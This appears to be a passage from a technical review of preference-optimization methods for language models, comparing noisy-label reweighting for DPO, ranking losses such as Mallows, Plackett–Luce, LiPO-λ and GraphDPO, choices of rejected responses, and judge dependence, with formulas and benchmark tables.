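Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the ideal weights. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that response $a$ beats $b$, and $q$ the probability that the noisy data record it as the winner. A label for $a$ should then outweigh a label for $b$ by the ratio

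$$\frac{\eta/(1-\eta)}{q/(1-q)}$$

With 20% flips, this ratio is 3.2 when $\eta$ is 0.9 but only 1.08 when $\eta$ is 0.55. Near-ties need almost no correction, because random flips barely change a vote that is already close to even.

Neither probability is known in practice, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights. Its inputs are the sum and difference of the two implicit rewards. They have no clean labels for this, so they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and train the network to choose weights that keep the language model's preferences the same for both versions.

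They trained Llama-2-7B with random flips and had GPT-5.1 compare each method's answers with ordinary DPO's on 800 prompts. The table gives the share of outright wins. Ties were common, so a share below 50% can still mean more wins than losses.

| Task and flip rate | rDPO | Qu and colleagues' method | Fixed weight $\sigma(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 45.4% | 61.6% | 55.0% |
| Summaries, 30% | 53.6% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
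| Summaries, 40% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 49.4% |
| Dialogue, 20% | 44.5% | 65.1% | 62.6% |
| Dialogue, 30% | 49.9% | 74.0% | 63.9% |
| Dialogue, 40% | 41.4% | 40.6% | 37.5% |

The fixed weight in the last column is the model's own probability that the label is right. Multiplying it by DPO's factor gives $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, which is also the formula for the information in a comparison. Near-ties then get the most weight, and labels that strongly contradict the model get little because the rule treats them as probably wrong. This rule achieves much of the gain at flip rates of 20% and 30%.

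When 40% of the labels are flipped, correct labels become hard to tell from flipped ones. In the dialogue task, the network gave correct labels an average weight of 0.52 and flipped labels 0.50. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the averages were 0.72 and 0.33.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose an analyst knows the true gap $d$ between two responses and has to decide from one label whether someone flipped it, when both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Even the best rule is wrong with probability

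$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This probability is 50% for a tie, 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every flipped label among $n$ pairs requires all the gaps to be on the order of $\log n$, which is about 12 for 150,000 pairs. The paper's method therefore reverses only labels that strongly contradict the model. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the flip rate grew, and it beat DPO trained on the original labels.

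### Whether random flips resemble noise that depends on rank

Flipping labels at a uniform rate is a poor model of a falling scale, which acts like a higher flip rate for closer pairs. Halving the scale has the same effect as flipping 25% of the labels when two responses are nearly equal, 20% when the gap between them is 2, and 10% when it is 4. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests its methods with noise that flips close pairs more often, which it describes as more realistic than uniform noise, and reports that they are robust to it.

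Correcting every pair at the same rate also does not fix the distortion between upper and lower ranks. Suppose pairs from the top, middle and bottom of a ranking have scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5. For close values, these correspond to flip rates of 0%, 15% and 25%, or 13% on average. If a developer uses rDPO with the average rate, the estimated gaps are 1.36, 0.95 and 0.68 times their true size. The top gaps are still twice as large as they should be relative to the bottom ones. For close values, the correction has about the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

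A constant flip rate would be right within one part of the ranking if some annotators order that part carefully and the rest guess, because guessers reverse half of their pairs however large the gap between the answers. If all annotators become somewhat noisier instead, they reverse clear differences less often than close ones. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by having annotators rank answers whose order is known.

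Luo and colleagues allow label flips to depend on the features of the responses, but their proof requires the initial DPO fit to point in the right direction. If a biased reward model's labels consistently favour long answers, the initial DPO model will probably favour them too. The biased labels then agree with that model and keep their full weight, while correct labels that contradict the bias may look like errors.

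Qu and colleagues' network could in principle adjust for rank, because the sum of the implicit rewards gives some information about a pair's overall quality. But the flips in their experiments were random, so low-quality pairs were no less reliable than the others, and the network had no link between quality and reliability to learn.

A developer who has measured flip rates separately for each part of the ranking could use rDPO with a different $\varepsilon$ for each pair. The average loss would still be correct, but dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ would give the noisiest pairs the largest updates. Multiplying each pair's loss by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ would reduce the variance and leave a net weight of $1-2\varepsilon$. A bottom pair with a flip rate of 39% would then count 0.22 times as much as a reliable one. When a pair's values are close, this weight equals the scale, so a developer who has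 estimated the scale at each rank could use it as the weight.

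## Training experiments that compare ways of using a ranking

Theory can show which comparisons are most informative and which errors are most harmful, but measuring how much either affects a trained model's answers requires experiments. Several teams have taken one set of ranked responses, turned it into training data in different ways, trained a copy of the same model on each version and compared the results.

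Two benchmarks recur in these experiments. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and an AI judge compares the trained model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a *length-controlled* win rate that adjusts for length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems with reference answers from an earlier GPT-4.

### How many ranks to use

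Tang and Feng tested how many places of a ranking to use. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them. Tang and Feng then cut each ranking off after one, two, three or four places. A top-4 ranking is the same as the full ranking here, because only one response is left for fifth place.

Their main loss comes from a *Mallows model*, which assumes one central ranking and makes other rankings exponentially less probable the more they differ from it. In the version they use, the probability that a response wins a choice among $K$ is

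$$P = \frac{\phi^{d}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{K-1}}$$

where $d$ is the number of better responses in the set and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. If $\phi = 0.5$, the best of five responses wins 52% of the time and the second-best 26%. In a pair, the better response wins 67% of the time however large the gap in value, because the model depends only on order. Writing $\hat r_s$ for the implicit reward of the response at rank $s$, the loss for a top-k ranking is

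$$-\log\phi(x)\left[\sum_{s=1}^{k-1}(K-s)\,\sigma(\hat r_{s+1}-\hat r_s)+\sum_{j=k+1}^{K}\sigma(\hat r_j-\hat r_k)\right]$$

The first sum compares neighbouring responses within the top k, giving more weight to pairs near the top, and the second compares the last ranked response with each unranked one. The factor in front gives more weight to prompts with less noisy preferences.

GPT-4.1-mini judged the results. The brackets hold standard errors for AlpacaEval 2 and 95% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard:

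| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest, DPO | 40.2% (1.7) | 41.2% (0.4) | 32.6% (30.6–34.7) |
| Highest against lowest, Mallows | 48.7% (1.7) | 39.3% (0.3) | 36.5% (34.3–38.6) |
| Best of five, Mallows | 51.2% (1.7) | 39.2% (0.3) | 36.3% (34.6–37.9) |
| Top two, Mallows | 53.0% (1.7) | 42.0% (0.3) | 37.2% (35.0–39.4) |
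| Top three, Mallows | 52.6% (1.7) | 41.1% (0.3) | 37.7% (35.8–39.8) |
| Top four, Mallows | 51.1% (1.7) | 39.9% (0.3) | 37.4% (35.5–39.2) |

Changing the loss improved results more than adding ranks. Trained on the same single pairs, a model using the Mallows loss scored 8.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than one using DPO. Replacing the pairs with top-two rankings added another 4.3 points. The gradient of the Mallows loss on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. Apart from a per-prompt factor, this is the fixed weighting that protected DPO against flipped labels in Qu and colleagues' tests, so part of the gain may come from giving little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model.

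The decline after two ranks is weak evidence that the lower ranks do harm. The plain win rate falls by 1.9 points from top two to top four, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 2.4 points if the errors are independent), and Arena-Hard shows no decline. The length-controlled win rate falls by 2 points, several times its standard error. But these standard errors only describe how precisely the benchmark measures one trained model, and a second training run could give a different score.

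### Why the extra ranks changed so little

Tang and Feng suggest that longer rankings add noise or burden annotators, since people find it harder to order the remaining candidates. Burden can't explain their own result, because the reward model scored each response separately, so a full ranking took the same work as a top-two ranking. The lower scores could still be less accurate, but differentiating the loss suggests a simpler explanation for the result.

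At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, and every sigmoid in the loss has a slope of 1/4. For responses A to E, the top-two loss then pushes A up by $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$. It pushes B down by 1 for losing to A and up by $\tfrac34$ for beating C, D and E, a net push of −0.25. C, D and E also get −0.25 each. The same sum for the other depths gives the following pushes, in units of $-\beta\log\phi(x)$:

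| Implicit rewards | Ranks used | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Any depth | +1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| A ahead by 2, the rest equal | Best only | +0.42 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| A ahead by 2, the rest equal | Top two, three or four | +0.42 | +0.33 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The first update is therefore identical at every depth. The second rank begins to matter once training has raised A above the other responses, and the third only after it has also raised B above C, D and E. Early in training, the model learns the same thing whether the lower responses are ordered perfectly or randomly. How long this lasts depends on $\beta$, but this loss should produce similar results for two, three and four ranks even if the lower ranks are reliable.

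A Plackett–Luce loss would make a better test, because it raises B from the first update. Tang and Feng report that this loss gave a win rate of 48.1% when it used only the best response and 47.7% when it used the top two. After length control, the rates were 41.3% and 40.1%. Adding the second rank therefore did not help in this experiment either.

### One pair or all pairs

In the same study, DPO did worse when trained on all pairs than when trained on just the highest and lowest responses. A top-two ranking of five responses implies seven pairs: A over each of the other four, and B over C, D and E. Training on all seven gave a length-controlled win rate of 33.0% (standard error 0.2), compared with 41.2% for the single pair. Without length control the gap was only 1.8 points, which suggests that the model trained on all pairs wrote longer answers. That model also did worse on UltraFeedback's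 test prompts, with 52.0% against 62.4% (standard errors of about 1).

The rankings themselves can't be at fault, because the Plackett–Luce loss reached 40.1% after length control on the same top-two rankings. Training on all pairs took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5, probably because each pair entered training as a separate example. The model would then have made about seven times as many updates, with A and B each appearing in four of every seven. InstructGPT's first reward model overfitted under similar conditions. A fairer comparison would keep the number of updates equal.

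Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, came closer to that comparison by averaging all pairs from a prompt into one loss. They pooled four existing UltraFeedback responses with five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM and kept eight per prompt. They then trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B and measured how often judges preferred each model's answers to those it gave before preference training:

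| Construction | Qwen, reward model as judge | Qwen, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Mistral, reward model as judge | Mistral, GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | 60.8% | 58.0% | 71.9% | 74.8% |
| Best against the rest | 60.3% | 58.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| All pairs | 63.8% | 57.2% | 85.3% | 82.8% |
| Whole list (Plackett–Luce) | 63.0% | 57.1% | 83.8% | 83.5% |

Zhao and colleagues give no standard errors, but with GPT-4 Turbo's 805 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.2 to 1.5 for Mistral. Using more than one pair therefore made a large difference for Mistral and almost none for Qwen on that benchmark. The Mistral comparison is not perfectly matched, because each method used its best $\beta$, which was 0.01 for the single pair and 0.05 for the others.

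The order of the seven lower responses mattered much less. Best-against-the-rest ignores that order, yet it beat training on all pairs by 3.9 points when scored by GPT-4 Turbo and lost by 0.9 points when scored by the reward model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that varying the rejected responses helps more than varying the chosen ones. They think the lowest response is often trivial, and that using several rejected responses reduces its effect.

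All pairs and the whole-list loss gave nearly the same results in this experiment, as Han and Xu's theory would suggest.

### Which response to reject

A developer who generates hundreds of responses per prompt has to decide how low the rejected one should score. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had four models write 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The models were two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one fine-tuned only on chat examples and the other instruction-tuned by the company that released it. ArmoRM scored the responses. For each prompt, the team picked seven: the highest- and lowest-scored, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each of the four models with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 models.

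Rejecting the response whose score was two standard deviations below the mean generally worked best. If scores are normally distributed, this is roughly the fifth-lowest of 200. When the highest-scored response was the chosen one, rejecting this response instead of the lowest-scored one raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 43.1% to 48.1%. Xiao and colleagues describe their best pairing, at 48.2%, as about 3 points better than usual practice, but they compare it with pairing the best and worst of only five responses, which gave 45.2%.

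They repeated some of the pairings for this model with 400 responses per prompt. Before DPO, its length-controlled win rate was 23.8%.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 42.0% |
| Highest | 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| Highest | 1 below | 48.3% |
| Highest | Mean | 48.2% |
| Highest | 1 above | 42.3% |
| Highest | 2 above | 28.4% |
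| 2 above | Lowest | 39.4% |
| 2 above | 2 below | 50.7% |
| 2 above | 1 above | 35.2% |

Rejected responses that scored anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. Results were much worse when the chosen and rejected responses had similar scores, although none of the 84 models performed worse after DPO than before it.

Xiao and colleagues report no standard errors, but two of their extra runs give a rough idea of the noise. These runs rejected the responses nearest to three and four standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of 200 normally distributed scores averages 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so both rules would usually pick the lowest response. The three models, including the one that always rejected the lowest response, scored 43.1%, 43.6% and 44.1%, so a gap of 5 points is large by comparison.

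Scores for the same recipe differ more between teams. Xiao and colleagues quote an earlier team's score of 48.2% for DPO on the best and worst of five responses, but their own run of that recipe reached 45.2%. The gain from sampling hundreds of responses is therefore much less certain than the harm from using the lowest-ranked one as the rejected response.

The problem hardly arises with smaller sets, because the lowest of five normally distributed scores averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five, while still training on one pair per prompt, raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 31.9% to 45.2% and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 22.0% to 31.0%. The final recipe in *Finding the Sweet Spot* takes the chosen response from the whole set and the rejected one from five random responses. Results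 mostly improved as the set grew from 5 to 200 responses, though they dropped slightly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

### Why the lowest-scored response trains worse

Rejecting the lowest-scored response gave the worse model, even though it should give the cleanest labels. One explanation is that the lowest scores are unreliable, since selecting an extreme score also selects for error, but this doesn't make the pair's label wrong. Suppose the reward model's errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the responses' quality does. The highest-scored of 400 responses is then worse than an average-scored one about 2% of the time, and almost never worse than the lowest-scored one.

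Unreliability could still matter if the reward model gave some responses its lowest scores because of a harmless feature, such as an unusual format. The chosen response would be better than the rejected one, but the model being trained would also learn to avoid the format. Rescoring the lowest-scored responses with a different reward model would show how often this happens.

Xiao and colleagues prefer the explanation that pairs of the highest and lowest responses are too easy and the model overfits. These pairs had the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked. As they increased the number of responses, the loss approached its lower limit. The length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 responses, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

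Their mathematical argument for this is weak. They put the gap in reward-model scores, which grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ responses, into $\log\sigma$ and conclude that the training signal fades. But DPO's loss uses implicit rewards, not reward-model scores, and these start at zero for every pair. The argument would fail here even with reward-model scores, because Zhao and colleagues describe ArmoRM's scores as lying between 0 and 1. The largest possible gap, 1, gives $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, which is far from saturation.

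The size of the gap can't be the whole cause either. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 400 responses is about 3 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest is about 3 below. Pairing the highest response with one 2 standard deviations below the mean gives a gap of about 5 standard deviations, and so does pairing one 2 standard deviations above the mean with the lowest. But the model trained on the first pairing scored 49.1% and the model trained on the second scored 39.4%, so something about the lowest responses themselves must make them poor training material.

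The lowest-ranked responses may be rare failures. Learning to avoid an answer that the model writes once in 400 attempts does little to improve its usual answers, but the training loss will still fall quickly if the failure is easy to recognise. Testing on new prompts could distinguish this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model would do worse on new highest–lowest pairs than on those it trained on, while a model that had learned an easy but unhelpful distinction would do well on new highest–lowest pairs and poorly on pairs of ordinary responses.

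### Giving more weight to the top

Rather than discard the lower responses, a developer can keep all pairs and weight them unequally. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed a method from search engines, where a mistake in the first few results matters most. Their best version, LiPO-λ, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

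where $\psi_i$ is a response's average probability of beating the others and $\tau_i$ is its current rank by implicit reward. The first factor is large when the scorer sees a clear difference in quality, and the second when the two responses are far apart in the model's own order or near its top. In the running example, once the model has the right order, A over B gets about 12 times the weight of D over E, and A over E about 70 times.

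The team trained a small model, T5-large, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer questions in dialogues. It used eight responses per prompt, which a larger model had compared in pairs. The AI judge, PaLM 2, compared the new answers with the target answers from earlier training. Separately, human raters picked the best of three answers, one from each method:

| Loss | Summaries, AI judge | Dialogue, AI judge | Summaries, picked by raters | Dialogue, picked by raters |
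|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 67.1% ± 1.2 | 44.8% ± 1.0 | 19% | 20% |
| Whole list (Plackett–Luce) | 67.1% ± 1.1 | 43.3% ± 1.0 | 16% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% ± 1.1 | 47.9% ± 1.0 | 40% | 27% |

The 95% intervals on the AI judge's figures show a clear gain for LiPO-λ in dialogue and an uncertain one for summaries, where the human raters' preference was much stronger. With an 11-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.4 points for summaries and 1.0 for dialogue. The whole-list loss, which Rafailov and colleagues had proposed without testing, again did no better than equally weighted pairs.

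The result can't be attributed to rank alone, because LiPO-λ also uses the size of each difference in quality. Replacing either factor with a constant worked less well. Most of the loss functions performed better with lists of more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew longer.

The weights in LiPO-λ come from a ranking measure called *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG). It discounts each response's quality according to its rank in the model's order, adds up the results and divides by the highest total that any order could reach. A response in second place counts 63% as much as it would in first place, and one in eighth place counts 32% as much. According to *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024), the discount was meant to reflect search users' focus on the top results. It was therefore not designed to correct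 for unreliable lower ranks, although it also reduces the effect of errors there.

Zhao and colleagues trained on NDCG more directly. NDCG changes only when two responses swap places in the ranking, so it has no useful gradient, and their method replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, its win rate was 61.6% for Qwen and 87.5% for Mistral, compared with 58.7% and 86.1% for LiPO-λ's weighting. Both differences are within about two standard errors. A closer approximation to NDCG made the results worse, possibly because the exact measure separates good responses of nearly equal quality too sharply. The team's revised version, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025), reports that losses based on NDCG also improve the model's ranking accuracy more than Bradley–Terry losses do.

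One of their 2024 tests suggests that the lower ranks were useful. When the loss counted only the top four places in a list of eight, Qwen's win rate fell from 64.3% to 61.9% according to one reward model and from 61.4% to 59.4% according to another. In Tang and Feng's experiment, by contrast, ranking depth made little difference. The lower ranks may have been easier to order correctly in the 2024 test, because its eight responses came from several models and probably differed more in quality than Tang and Feng's five samples from a single model.

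*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) introduces f-RPO, which instead puts more weight on the bottom of the ranking. The method treats higher-ranked responses as samples from a good distribution and lower-ranked ones as samples from a bad distribution, and trains the model to tell the two apart. A response counts as chosen in proportion to the number of responses ranked below it, and a comparison gets more weight the further apart the two ranks are. For five responses, the initial pushes are in the proportions +0.40, +0.26, +0.07, −0.19 and −0.54, from highest-ranked to lowest. E, the lowest-ranked response, receives 74% of the downward push, slightly less than the 82% it receives under Plackett–Luce.

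Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with five random seeds, and two versions of f-RPO beat both the Plackett–Luce loss and Tang and Feng's Mallows loss in ranking and answer quality. They took the responses from five models of varying ability and kept only rankings whose neighbouring scores were well separated. This removes most of the uncertain comparisons at the bottom, so the experiment doesn't show that emphasising the lowest rank is safe when the order there is unreliable.

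### Leaving ties unordered

A whole-list loss requires a complete order even when some responses are equally good. If A and B are correct answers and C, D and E are wrong, the loss's first update on the order A, B, C, D, E pushes C up by 0.22 even though C is wrong.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, avoid this with a method called GraphDPO. It compares each response only with those that are strictly worse:

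$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\hat r_i)}{\exp(\hat r_i)+\sum_{j \text{ worse than } i}\exp(\hat r_j)}$$

In the example, one loss compares A with C, D and E, and the other compares B with the same three, but neither compares A with B. If we add the two losses, the first update pushes A and B up by 0.75 each and each wrong answer down by 0.50. The method averages the losses instead, which halves these numbers.

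They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight fresh responses per prompt and tested them on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). The scores are percentages of correct answers or passed tests, with standard deviations over several training runs:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, highest against lowest | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |
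| Whole list (Plackett–Luce) | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| LiPO-λ | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |

A version that also trained on known correct solutions did slightly better. The standard deviations measure variation between training runs but not the effect of the choice of test problems, which adds about 1.5 points of uncertainty on MATH-500.

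The mathematics results provide no evidence about the value of deeper rankings, because those answers are either right or wrong. Liu, Sun and colleagues make the same point about GSM8K. Only the programming task has finer levels, based on the share of tests a program passes, and just 17.8% of its prompts produced three or more levels among eight responses from the starting model. Gains over that model were 16.8 points on prompts with two levels and 36.2 points on prompts with four or more. But prompts with more levels may have left more room for improvement, and this comparison doesn't include a loss that ignores the middle levels.

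Other differences in training may explain part of GraphDPO's lead. With only two responses per prompt, its main loss is the same as DPO's, yet it scored 88.8% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for the DPO baseline that could choose from eight responses. GraphDPO's separate penalty for departing from the reference model could account for this gap. Its score rose to 92.0% with four responses and 92.4% with eight, so most of the gain from adding responses came from the increase from two to four.

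### How much the results depend on the judge

A program can check the answers in GraphDPO's tests, but most of the other experiments rely on AI judges. Tang and Feng's results show how much scores can depend on the judge and on length control. On AlpacaEval 2, their top-two Mallows model beat DPO by 12.8 points before length control and by 0.7 after it. On Arena-Hard, it led by 4.6 points when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it scored 25.8% (95% interval 24.1–27.5) and DPO scored 25.9% (24.7–27.3). The Mallows loss on single pairs, which uses none of the middle ranks, scored highest with this judge, at 27.4%.

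The top-two method's lead over DPO also varied with the model. For Gemma-2-9B, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the top-two method scored 51.0% and DPO 49.4%, with overlapping intervals. For Mistral-7B, the top-two method had a plain win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.9% for DPO, but the two methods scored almost the same on Arena-Hard (16.8% and 16.9%) with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

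A judge that resembles the scorer can also score methods too highly when they copy the scorer's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used ArmoRM both to rank the training responses and to judge the results, so they added other judges to limit this effect. In the LiPO experiments, T5-large was trained with each of the three losses compared above. The model that labelled the training data preferred its summaries to the target answers 88% to 91% of the time, but PaLM 2 preferred them only 67% to 68% of the time.

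Human rankings are even rarer in these experiments. Liu, Qin and colleagues ran one small test on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations in which people had ranked the responses, training on about 2,600 prompts with three ranked responses each. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the trained models' answers beat the target answers 27.1% of the time for LiPO-λ, 25.5% for all pairs and 23.5% for the whole-list loss. The test had only 155 prompts, so the highest and lowest rates differ by between five and six prompts. Ranking three responses also means picking the best and then choosing between the other two, and one choice after the first is too few to show whether reliability falls further down a list.
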